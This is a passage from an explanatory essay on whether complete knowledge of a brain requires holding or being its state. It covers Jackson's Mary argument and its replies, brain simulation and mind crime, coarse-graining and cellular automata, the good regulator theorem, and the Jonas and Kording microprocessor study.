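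Researchers already work as part of a larger system. Users of the mouse data can query a remote database without downloading the images. Bae and colleagues, for example, looked up a single neuron and found 1,412 synapses through which it sends signals. Of these, 662 were onto excitatory cells, which make other cells more likely to fire, and 275 were onto inhibitory cells, which make them less likely to. They also identified 365 synapses onto cells whose activity the project had recorded in the living mouse.

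After a query like this, the person knows a few numbers and roughly how far to trust them. The machine stores the record and can search it, but it looks up that neuron only when someone tells it to. Together they can answer any question for which someone has devised a method that runs in a reasonable time, far more than either could answer alone.

Together, the neuroscientist and her machines could hold the full state of the man's brain at the scan's level of detail and still have room to calculate. But even with the machines, she doesn't know whether he speaks Portuguese, because nobody has devised a way to tell that from a scan.

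## Whether knowing a state completely means being in it

The neuroscientist and her machines can hold a record with as many possible states as the man's brain. According to premise 3 of the argument against complete knowledge, such a record either is a copy of the brain or turns the observer into one. If so, she can't know the man completely and still be a separate person studying him.

But premise 3 threatens her separateness only if holding such a record instantiates the brain, rather than only describing it the way a printed score describes a quartet.

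### Four copies of a brain

The scan on her disks describes the man's brain but doesn't instantiate it, however much detail it contains. Suppose one entry shows that nerve cell A is firing, and another shows that a strong synapse connects A to cell B. In the man's head, the firing of A makes B more likely to fire a few thousandths of a second later. On the disk, the entry for A has no effect on the entry for B, and changing A's entry would leave all the others as they were.

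Now suppose she encrypts the scan. She generates a random key with as many bits as the scan, then flips every bit of the scan where the key has a 1. The encrypted file has exactly as many possible states as the scan had. But without the key it carries no information about the brain, because every possible scan of that length would produce the same file under some key. The key alone carries no information about the brain either, because it is random. Together, the file and the key hold the man's full state.

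Encryption software normally uses a much shorter key, often 256 bits. A file encrypted that way still holds the state in principle, because someone could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and would almost certainly find only one that produced anything like a brain, but nobody could finish the search. Files of the same length can therefore be easy to read, impossible to read in practice, or without any information about the brain, and none of them has a brain's organisation.

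A running simulation has something like it. The computer loads the scan and repeatedly calculates what each cell will do next, so changing the entry for A changes what the program calculates for B, much as a change in A would affect B in the man's head. If instantiating a brain means running a process with the same organisation, the simulation instantiates the brain at the level of cells and synapses, but not at the level of molecules, because the computer contains no dopamine.

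If the neuroscientist pauses the simulation and saves its memory to a disk, the disk contains every bit that the computer had at that moment. But the disk isn't running the man's brain, as the computer was, because the state stored on it doesn't go on to produce the next one.

People who accept this still disagree about whether the simulation would have experiences. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, think the right organisation is enough for experience. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A functionalist can reply that a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and that minds may be more like calculations than rain.

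Cryptography makes the functionalist's position harder to state. Since 2009, cryptographers have known how to run any program on encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer that simulated the man's brain this way would carry out every step of the ordinary simulation, but nobody without the key could tell which cells were firing. Functionalists would have to decide whether organisation still counts when nobody can detect it without a key.

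In the last case, a machine rearranges the neuroscientist's brain until every cell and synapse matches the man's at noon. Whoever wakes up speaks Portuguese and remembers the man's childhood, but doesn't remember being a neuroscientist, and nothing in the brain records that its state came from someone else. She is in the same position as Bob, whose qubit took on a state he couldn't describe. If the machine left her enough of her own memory to know whose state she was in, her brain would no longer match the man's.

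In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagined a smaller change that leaves the observer in place. A man called Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look identical to everyone else. If someone shuffles them out of his sight, he sorts them into the same groups again. He says he sees two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue. Scientists learn everything physical about his eyes and brain but still don't know what the extra colour looks like. Then Fred dies, and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else.

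The person who receives it can see the extra colour and still remembers who she is. Jackson thinks she has learned something about Fred, but not what it is like to be him. Only Fred can know, as a fact about himself, "I am Fred, and I am seeing this colour."

The scan, the encrypted file, the simulation and the rearranged brain can all have the same number of possible states, so counting states can't show that a complete record is a copy in the sense premise 3 needs. Defenders of the premise need a separate reason to think that knowing a state completely requires being in it, and Jackson's better-known example may provide one.

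### What Mary learns

Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows everything about physics, chemistry and the nervous system, including what happens in people's brains when they look at ripe tomatoes. Then somebody lets her out, and she sees something red for the first time.

Jackson used Mary against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument in this form:

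1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical about other people.
2. Before her release, she doesn't know everything about other people, because she learns something about them when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

In Premise 1, "physical" covers all of completed science and the causal facts that follow from it. Jackson thinks Mary could learn all this in her room, because physics can be studied without a colour television.

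Premise 2 rests on a widely shared intuition. Locke discussed a version of it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a human nose, but not what ammonia smells like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner in which 82% of people answered that Mary would not know in her room what it is like to see red.

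Jackson argues that if physicalism were true, Mary would already know what seeing red is like and wouldn't have to imagine it. He isn't claiming that she couldn't imagine it. He also denies that she merely failed to work out what followed from what she knew, since she wouldn't leave the room thinking that better logic could have told her what seeing red is like.

He also insists that the knowledge Mary lacks is about other people. Before her release she had never experienced red, so there were no facts about her own experience of it. But other people were seeing red all along, and when she sees a tomato she realises that their experiences had a feature she knew nothing about.

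A physicalist can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because learning something need not mean learning a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. If he has forgotten that he is John, he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something, but arguably he already knew that fact in another way.

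Most physicalists who reply to Jackson think Mary is in a similar position. They think she finds a new way of thinking about a physical property of people's brains that she had already studied in her room. Other physicalists deny that she gains factual knowledge, or any knowledge at all.

### Knowledge as a physical state

Ismael and Rovelli (2025), in *A response to Mary*, accept that Mary learns something, but argue that physicalism itself predicts this.

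If physicalism is true, a person's knowledge is a physical state of that person. For Mary to know where Robert is, for example, something in her brain has to differ depending on whether he is in China or India. Ismael and Rovelli call the states in which she knows about something K-states. Her textbooks put her in K-states about what happens in people's brains when they see red. Seeing red herself puts her in what they call an R-state, in which she knows what red looks like. They see no reason why any of her K-states should also be an R-state.

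They compare Mary to a computer that checks whether other computers are broken. The computer can have complete information about what being broken involves, but if it breaks down itself, it enters a new physical state, which differs from the state of knowing that another computer is broken. Nobody would take this as evidence that computers have non-physical properties.

Ismael and Rovelli's other example is a room full of small robots, each with sensors, a memory and a light bulb on top. When a robot reaches the red spot on the floor, its bulb comes on and stays on. Every robot's memory lists the positions of all the robots and which bulbs are lit. They stipulate that a robot knows a physical fact if someone could learn it by reading the robot's memory, and that a robot knows what it is like to be at the red spot if it has been there.

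One of the robots, Mary, knows all the relevant physical facts whether or not her bulb is on. When she reaches the red spot, she comes to know what it is like to be there, although nothing non-physical has happened.

Mary's complete knowledge doesn't break the counting limit, even though the relevant facts include the contents of every robot's memory. Every memory always contains the same accurate list, so the list also determines what is in all of them, just as the state of one glued coin determines the state of the other.

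These examples count against premise 3 as it stands. A complete record of other computers or robots doesn't put the observer in their state. But the examples also suggest that there is something the observer can get only by being in that state.

It is less clear whether the examples answer Jackson, because he had already conceded much of what they show. In 1986 he wrote that physicalists can happily accept that Mary's brain changes when she sees red. He objected that she also learns something about other people. When the robot Mary's bulb comes on, she learns nothing about the other robots with lit bulbs, because her memory already listed them.

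Ismael and Rovelli call Mary's new knowledge reflexive, meaning that people express it with words such as "I" and "this state". Jackson had set such knowledge aside in 1982, saying that only Fred could know, of himself, that he was seeing the colour. Ismael and Rovelli's reply shows that a purely physical world could contain knowledge available only to someone in a certain state. It does not by itself explain why being in that state would tell Mary anything about other people.

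The comparison with John offers one. Once Mary has seen red, she can think "seeing red is like *this*" and apply the thought to other people whose brains are in the same state. She would then know something about them that she couldn't have thought before, even if her textbooks described the property she is thinking of.

### Abilities instead of facts

*What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) proposes that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. On this view, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it.

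A simple machine shows how someone could have all the facts about a pattern but lack the ability to recognise it. The machine recognises patterns by comparing the signal from its camera with stored templates, and it makes a new template whenever a new pattern appears in front of the camera. It can also store written descriptions, but it has no way to turn them into templates. It could therefore have a perfect description of a pattern and still be unable to recognise it until the pattern appeared in front of the camera, which would give the machine a template but no new facts.

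On this account, Mary needs to see red for much the same reason that a learner needs to get on a bicycle. Seeing red is the usual way to acquire the abilities, but it need not be the only way. A surgeon who could alter her brain precisely enough might give her those abilities while she was still in her room.

Jackson accepts that Mary gains these abilities but thinks she also gains something else. He imagines that she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing a tomato, she first thinks she knows more about other people's experiences, then worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so Jackson concludes that she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about others. He admits that he can't prove she has.

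Other critics have looked for cases where someone has the abilities or the knowledge but not both. The philosopher Earl Conee described Martha, who is so good at visualising colours that she can picture any shade midway between two she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it looks like until she does. In the opposite case, a person who can't imagine colours stares at something green, and surely knows what green looks like while doing so.

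Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, knowing how to imagine red means knowing, about some method, that it is a way to imagine red. But a defender of Lewis can answer that Mary already knew this fact in theoretical terms and now knows it in a practical way.

According to Schwarz in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, nearly everyone who writes about Lewis takes him to say that knowing what red is like involves no factual knowledge, which misunderstands what he meant by "information". Lewis rejected phenomenal information, meaning information that would rule out possibilities left open by complete physical knowledge.

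*Knowing What It Is Like* describes a tension that helps explain why the argument has lasted. It seems that nobody can know what an experience is like without having had it, and that anyone who knows this must know an answer to the question "What is it like?" Lewis's view explains the first point well, since abilities often take practice. It explains the second less well, because an ability isn't the kind of thing that answers a question.

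### RoboMary

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would have anything left to learn if her physical knowledge were complete. In 1991 he imagined her captors trying to fool her with a blue banana. He argued that she would see through the trick, because she knows what colour bananas are and exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her. A defender of Jackson can reply that even if she recognised the colour at once, she would acquire a new concept as she looked, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete.

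Dennett's later paper, *What RoboMary Knows*, replaces Mary with a robot. RoboMary is a standard Mark 19, except that she came with black-and-white cameras instead of the usual colour ones. The rest of her hardware can handle colour. She knows every physical fact about how a Mark 19 works.

In one version of the story, RoboMary can't feed colour signals into her own system, so she builds a detailed model of herself and calculates the state it would enter if it saw a ripe tomato. She then adjusts her own state until it matches. She can now remember, imagine and recognise red as well as any other Mark 19, though her cameras have never detected a colour.

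RoboMary used only physical information to put herself in the state that Mary was supposed to lack. This may seem like cheating, but Jackson argued that no amount of physical information would be enough. If Dennett has described a real possibility, Jackson's argument fails for any creature that can rewire itself.

*What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) argues that Dennett's reasoning is flawed, and that the flaw is deeper than an ambiguity in the word "knows". The flaw depends on whether Dennett is right that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in.

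RoboMary is less useful to someone who thinks that a description is all anyone needs, because she calculated a complete description of the state and then entered it. She did so without seeing a tomato, which suggests that knowing what red looks like depends on the observer's present state and not on how it came about. A perfect duplicate of someone who has seen red would presumably know what red looks like too, even if it had only just come into existence.

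### Trivial and removable obstacles

Another physicalist reply is that either Mary's ignorance has a trivial cause from which we learn nothing about the world, or we can remove the cause and she will no longer be ignorant.

Suppose that Mary's sister Jane knows every physical fact, and also who is a woman and who is married, but has never come across the concept of a bachelor. She knows that Ursula is a woman, but she can't know that Ursula is not a bachelor. Ursula's being a woman still settles the question, and Jane can't see this only because she lacks the concept. Mary may be in the same position if she has never fully grasped the concept of red experience. Perhaps she picked up the word from colleagues, but she couldn't recognise the experience if she had it.

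To remove this obstacle, someone takes Mary out of the room and shows her all the colours, then gives her a drug that makes her forget which colour each object had. Back in the room, she can still picture the colour she calls "wow", which is the colour of ripe tomatoes, but she doesn't know that tomatoes have it.

She can find out by scanning her own brain while she imagines wow. The scan shows a pattern of activity, N. She already knows that seeing a tomato produces N in people's brains, so she concludes that tomatoes look wow.

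The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar character, Marianna, invented by Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna first sees colours on slides and abstract paintings and wonders which is the colour of the sky, then goes outside and finds out. The example separates getting to know a colour experience from learning that other people have it in a particular situation. According to the dilemma, complete physical knowledge would let her do the second without going outside.

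*Knowledge Argument*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests that a defender of Jackson could reply that if Mary scanned her own brain while experiencing red, this would amount to leaving the room. She would be relying on a match between an experience and a brain state that she had observed from the inside, whereas Jackson claimed that she couldn't deduce it from physical facts. She would also be assuming that the brain state feels the same to other people as it does to her.

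In a more ambitious version of the dilemma, Mary has never seen or imagined red, but her brain is set up so that she would recognise it. She studies which internal symbol a tomato would trigger and which one she uses when she thinks about red experiences, and works out that tomatoes cause red experiences. That might well give her the true sentence, but it leaves open the original question of whether she would also have what she gains by looking at a tomato.

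### Why experience should be an exception

A doctor can understand diabetes without having it, and an astronomer can understand exploding stars from a distance. Experience is the only case in which understanding something seems to require being in its state. A physicalist who says that Mary has to be in the state of having seen red therefore describes this exception without explaining it. Dualists can explain it, because they think experience has non-physical properties that are present in the experience itself but absent from any physical description.

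One physicalist answer is that Mary's case isn't a unique exception. Nobody can learn to swim from a book, and a map doesn't show readers where they are unless someone has marked the spot. Mary's case is like the first example if she gains abilities, as Lewis argues, and like the second if she gains the reflexive knowledge that Ismael and Rovelli describe. Jackson's point about other people still applies to both accounts.

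David Papineau and Katalin Balog answer it more directly. They suggested that people think about an experience by using a sample of it to stand for the whole kind, much as nobody can quote a word without producing the word itself inside the quotation marks. Mary couldn't think about the experience of red in this way in her room because she had no sample. Once she has one, she can use it to think about anyone's experience of red. Papineau later abandoned the theory, but Balog developed it further.

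This explains why experience is special without adding anything non-physical. On this theory, Mary's thought about red includes an experience of red, or an imagined one, whereas a doctor's thoughts about diabetes don't include the disease.

*Seeing Red*, an online essay, offers a related answer based on how human minds are built. It proposes that unconscious parts of the mind know some things more fully than the conscious part, which is better at using language but can't access everything they know. This would explain why colours seem both familiar and impossible to put into words. It would also explain why Mary's books can't help her, because people, unlike RoboMary, can't produce a pattern of activity in their visual system by reading a description of it.

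David Chalmers has argued that no answer of this sort can succeed. He imagines zombies, creatures physically identical to people but without any experience. If zombies share the feature that supposedly explains Mary's situation, such as thoughts built on the quotation model, the feature can't explain what sets her apart from them. If they lack it, the physical facts don't account for it, and physicalists still have the same problem. Physicalists can reply that zombies are impossible, or that zombies would be in a situation much like ours and would merely be wrong when they claimed to have experiences.

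Dualists also face a difficulty, because if physical causes fully explain what happens in Mary's brain, the non-physical redness of her experience plays no part in making her say "so that's what red looks like". In 1982 Jackson accepted this and argued that such properties might have no effect on the physical world. He later decided that nobody could know about properties with no effects, and that something must therefore be wrong with his argument.

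In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson holds that someone with enough information about the physical nature of our world could, in principle, deduce the redness of red. He came to think that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way, and that this representing is entirely physical. Other philosophers doubt that his new theory accounts for everything Mary seems to learn.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the right verdict on the knowledge argument is still controversial, and the discussion is unlikely to end soon. But many physicalists and dualists agree that someone with ordinary human abilities couldn't get from a textbook what Mary gets from seeing a red tomato. They disagree about whether this reveals something about the world or only about the limits of human abilities.

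### A limit that memory does not remove

More memory would not tell Mary what red looks like. Even if she had infinite memory and held the state of every atom in every brain, she would have more descriptions but would still be in her black-and-white room. Broad's archangel likewise has unlimited mathematical powers but can't predict the smell of ammonia. A toddler who knows no neuroscience learns what red looks like from a single glance. Mary's limit therefore differs from the counting limit, which an external observer can overcome by adding storage.

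Her ignorance does not limit what she can predict. She can work out who will call a tomato red, and when. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who could predict everything people would do and say at a ceremony for the war dead, although it had no feelings of compassion or piety. Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that such an observer would still lack a kind of explanation. People avoid pain because of how it feels, and an account of their nerve cells gives a different reason for what they do.

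Mary also doesn't have to copy anyone's full state. When she sees the tomato, her brain becomes more like other people's in one small respect and stays different in almost every other. If the man was looking at a tomato at noon, the neuroscientist may already know what that part of his experience was like, because she has seen tomatoes too. She would need only enough information from the scan to tell that he was seeing one. To know what Fred's extra colour is like, she would need a change to her visual system, but she wouldn't have to lose everything else that makes her who she is.

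So even if Jackson was right about what Mary lacked, premise 3 is too strong. Knowing what an experience is like may require having been in a state of the same kind, but it doesn't require a copy of the whole brain. A complete record won't produce the experience on its own.

### The cost of running a mind

The neuroscientist may have to run the scan to find out some things about the man. For example, she might want to know how he would react to the news of a friend's death, and have no quicker way to find out than to start the simulation and tell it the news.

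If the functionalists are right, someone will hear that news. He will remember the man's life up to the moment of the scan and may expect to get up and go home. To find out how the man would typically react, she might run the simulation a thousand times with slightly different wording, and a thousand people would then grieve for a friend who hadn't died.

She still wouldn't know from this what the grief was like, unless she had felt something similar. She is reading numbers from a computer, which puts her in much the same position as Mary with her textbooks. Running a mind can therefore improve her predictions, but if full knowledge means knowing what it is like to be in the state, the simulated man would have it and she wouldn't.

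The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the term "mind crime" for harm to minds inside a computation. The neuroscientist would be committing one only if the simulation has experiences. On Searle's view it would have none, so there would be nobody to harm. She can't find out by asking the simulation, because an accurate simulation of the man would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

The man may have consented to the scan without agreeing to this, and nobody can ask the new instance before it exists. Even if deleting a backed-up program is no worse than damaging property, as Aaronson thinks, restoring the simulation to its state at noon wouldn't undo any suffering it had already experienced.

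She could reduce the risk by running less of the brain. To find out whether the man speaks Portuguese, for instance, she might need only the parts that handle hearing and speech. Nobody knows how much of a brain would have to run before it had experiences of its own.

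## Understanding a system without holding its full state

The main reply to the capacity limit is that most knowledge, in science and in everyday life, doesn't require a system's full state. The neuroscientist considered simulating the man's whole brain to find out how he would react to a friend's death. The man's sister could probably give a decent answer without any scan, because she knows a few things about his character. Those facts capture almost none of his brain's state, but they may be enough for this question.

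### Three numbers for a gas

A balloon that holds four litres of air contains about 10²³ molecules. In classical physics, each has a position and a momentum in three directions, so the full state takes about 6 × 10²³ numbers. *Prediction* (2010) points out that the path of a single molecule in a room becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, so those numbers would be hard to use even if someone had them. But three numbers (the volume, the temperature and the amount of air) are enough to work out the pressure. If someone squeezes the balloon to half its volume at the same temperature, the pressure doubles.

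A small description can still be useless for prediction. Suppose the neuroscientist records only whether the top half of the balloon contains an odd or an even number of molecules. That is a single bit, but it changes whenever one molecule crosses the middle, so its current value doesn't help predict its value a second later. By contrast, the balloon's temperature in a minute depends on its current temperature, the room's temperature and how well the rubber conducts heat, and hardly at all on where each molecule is.

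So a coarse description works if it predicts its own future. Let F be the law that turns a full state s into the state a moment later, and let C be the rule that turns a full state into a coarse one. The description succeeds if there is a rule G for which

C(F(s)) = G(C(s)) for every full state s.

An observer can work out a system's future in full and then discard the detail, or discard the detail first and predict from what remains. If the two answers always agree, she doesn't need the detail to make the prediction. For a gas, they agree only approximately, and only for nearly all starting states.

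The counting argument still applies, but to coarse states instead of full states. An observer needs one record for each coarse state, however many full states each one covers. Even an observer inside the system can often manage this. A census-taker can know the population of a country that includes her, although she could never record the country's full state.

### Which states have short descriptions

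Unlike coarse-graining, compression shortens a description without discarding information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings.

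Most strings, and so most possible states, cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a billion bits. But a string that a short program can print has a low complexity, so this is a contradiction. Researchers can therefore show that a brain's complexity is low by finding a short description of it, but failing to find one doesn't show that its complexity is high.

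Brains and trained networks are more regular than systems picked at random from all possible states. A genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so many parts have to follow a repeated plan. The fruit fly's visual system is an extreme case. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 of its neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The neurons belong to 64 types, and much the same arrangement repeats in column after column behind the eye. Given the wiring and the assumption that neurons of one type behave alike, the model had only 734 unknown numbers.

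The fly's brain also seems to consist of fairly separate parts. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that small, independent groups of neurons best describe its dynamics, and that stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. An earlier analysis of the roundworm had some similar results.

A short description of a system can still be useless for understanding it. Suppose a neural network learns a board game only by playing against itself, and a short formula generates its random starting weights. The training program and the formula's starting value are then a very short description of the network's billions of trained weights. But to get the weights from that description, someone would have to repeat the whole training, and would then know no more about how the network chooses its moves. The full state of a gas, by contrast, is almost certainly incompressible,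 yet an engineer can learn most of what she wants to know about the gas from three numbers.

### Wolfram's claim

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that there is no shortcut to predicting many systems. He calls a system computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do after a million steps takes as much computing as working through all million steps. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

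His main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either white (0) or black (1). All the cells update at once at every step, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Some cellular automata are easy to predict. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. A run of black cells therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, so a run of 1,000 shrinks to 200 after 400 steps. Other rules produce patterns that look random or contain shapes that move and collide.

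Rule 110 is the most important of these because, with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can. A general shortcut for predicting it would also be a shortcut for every other computation, and some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable, as the halting problem is. When Israeli and Goldenfeld tested Wolfram's claim in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible.

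### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

The two physicists accepted that irreducible systems exist, but pointed out that Wolfram's pessimism depends on assuming that people want to predict every detail. For each rule, they tried to find a coarse description whose future could be predicted exactly from its present.

Their procedure divides the row into blocks of N cells and runs the rule for N steps at a time. It then sorts the possible blocks into groups and checks whether a block's group after those N steps depends only on the current groups of that block and its two neighbours. If it does, the groups behave like the cells of a new, simpler automaton. If not, the procedure tries another grouping. The number of groupings grows so fast with block size that the physicists could check every way of sorting blocks into two groups only for blocks of up to four cells. For larger blocks, they used a search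 that starts by merging two kinds of block and then merges any others that must be merged for consistency.

Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The pattern looks random, but three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row. Wide black runs therefore shrink by one cell at each end, just as they do under rule 128. If the coarse description keeps only whether each block of three cells is entirely black, it follows rule 128 exactly.

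| Original rule | What the coarse description keeps | How the coarse description behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 146, which looks random | Whether each block of three is all black | Black regions shrink steadily (rule 128) |
| 184, a simple model of traffic in one lane | The number of cars in each pair of cells | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
| 110, which can carry out any computation | Whether each block of five is 01010 | The pattern disappears at once (rule 0) |
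| 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals | No valid description found | Unknown |

In all, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the other 16 failed for some deep reason or because their computers were too slow, though in a longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that slow computers were the cause.

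The coarse descriptions lose two kinds of detail. One kind makes no lasting difference to the original system. Rule 110 has 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells, and the physicists could merge away 1,131 of them without affecting its long-run behaviour. This shortens the description very little, since identifying one of the remaining 2,965 blocks takes about 11.5 bits, compared with 12 for the full set.

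The large savings come from discarding detail that does affect the system's later behaviour. In rule 146, changing a few cells inside a block can alter the fine pattern at ever greater distances, without limit, while the coarse pattern stays exactly the same. An observer can ignore the change when predicting wide black regions, but not when predicting the colour of a particular cell a thousand steps later.

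Some of the 240 successes are trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a description that records only where that sequence occurs leaves almost nothing to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-colour automaton that, like Rule 110, can carry out any computation. Its designers had left part of the rule unspecified, and with one way of completing it, a coarse description can track three kinds of persistent structure while leaving out everything more complicated.

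They also argue that simple large-scale behaviour should be common. A table of what every group of three four-cell blocks does over four steps takes 16,384 bits, but it follows from the eight bits that define the original rule. In their numerical experiments, the less complex a rule's table was, the more often they could coarse-grain it, even when they excluded the most lopsided groupings. They say they could not prove the connection.

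Wolfram's claim still holds for anyone who wants the full state, but it doesn't follow that complex systems are unpredictable in every respect people care about. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, the system determines which coarse descriptions work, and people choose among those based on what interests them.

Whether the man can speak Portuguese looks like a good coarse variable. If he can speak it at noon, he will almost certainly be able to speak it at one o'clock, whatever his individual neurons do in between. But the neuroscientist doesn't have the rule C that would map his synapses to that one bit. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search for such rules by computer because their blocks were tiny.

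### How much a controller needs to know

Controlling a system often requires less information than describing it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much less in his law of requisite variety, which specifies the range of responses an effective regulator needs (*On Controllability of AI*, 2020).

Suppose that the weather can leave a greenhouse at any of nine temperatures, from 10 to 18 degrees, and a heater can add 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The heater can bring 10, 11 and 12 all to 12 degrees, the next three to 15, and the last three to 18. It can't do better than three final temperatures. In general, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, then

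number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Holding the greenhouse at exactly 18 degrees would take nine settings. But if the plants do well at anything from 16 to 18 degrees, a heater that can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees is enough, and choosing the setting requires knowing only whether the weather is cold, middling or warm. That takes about 1.6 bits, compared with 3.2 for the exact temperature and roughly 10²⁷ or more for the state of every molecule of air. Similarly, an anaesthetist can keep a patient unconscious for hours by watching a handful of measurements. She would need to know far more to keep every synapse in a particular state.

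In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published what became known as the good regulator theorem, in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system. This means that each state of the system has a counterpart in the regulator, but many states may share one, as the nine temperatures share three heater settings. The regulator can therefore be a coarse-graining of the system. If it had to be a full copy, every good controller would face the capacity limit.

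The theorem also proves less than its title suggests. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier blog posts that the theorem covers only regulators with no unnecessary complexity. A needlessly complex regulator might work perfectly without being a model in this sense. The original version also assumes that the regulator knows the system's exact state, which real controllers don't. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the theorem's premises are so unlikely to hold in practice that it has no immediate use for neural networks.

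Virgo and colleagues prove a version that does apply to agents with limited senses. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an outside observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, and on this view they are part of an interpretation that the observer can choose whether to adopt.

So very little follows from the fact that a controller has a model. A thermostat has one in the relevant sense, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) observes, and it need only distinguish "too cold" from "warm enough". It always reacts slightly late, because it can detect a cold draught only through the temperature drop it is meant to prevent. It still works well enough, though nothing in it could explain how a room loses heat.

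### A processor with every transistor recorded

The neuroscientist has the opposite problem, since she holds nearly all of the system's state but can explain very little of what it does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would help someone in her position by applying them to a microprocessor, which people already understand completely.

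Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how every transistor connects to the others. They had then used this wiring to build a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

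First they removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors aren't dedicated to that game, though a careless researcher might conclude that they are. They belong to simple circuits, like ones that add two numbers, and each game uses them differently.

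Other methods misled the researchers in much the same way. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though the researchers knew that none of the five they examined was directly involved in brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of the computation. With a statistical method for detecting influence, the researchers correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but in one game they missed the influence in the other direction. They also sorted the transistors into types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. The most successful analysis identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing, but this explains little about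 how the chip processes information.

Electrical engineering students learn a much better account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that adds or compares them, and stores the result. This account hardly mentions individual transistors. It is a coarse-graining that predicts its own future, since anyone who knows the instruction and the contents of the registers can work out what the registers will contain next. Standard methods of analysis, applied to a complete record of the chip, failed to produce this short and accurate explanation. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain.

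"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges limits to its findings. A brain isn't a processor, and its regions may be more specialised than a chip's. Studying the chip only while three games started up left much of its behaviour unexplored, and a program that repeated a single operation might have made the damage experiments more informative. The paper doesn't dismiss mapping connections as useless, because the simulator couldn't have been built without knowing the chip's wiring.

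The study also shows a weakness in Jain and Lichtman's test for understanding. The simulator perfectly reproduces the chip's activity and the effects of damage, so someone with a copy could pass most of the test without being able to say what an instruction is.

### From wiring to behaviour in worms and flies

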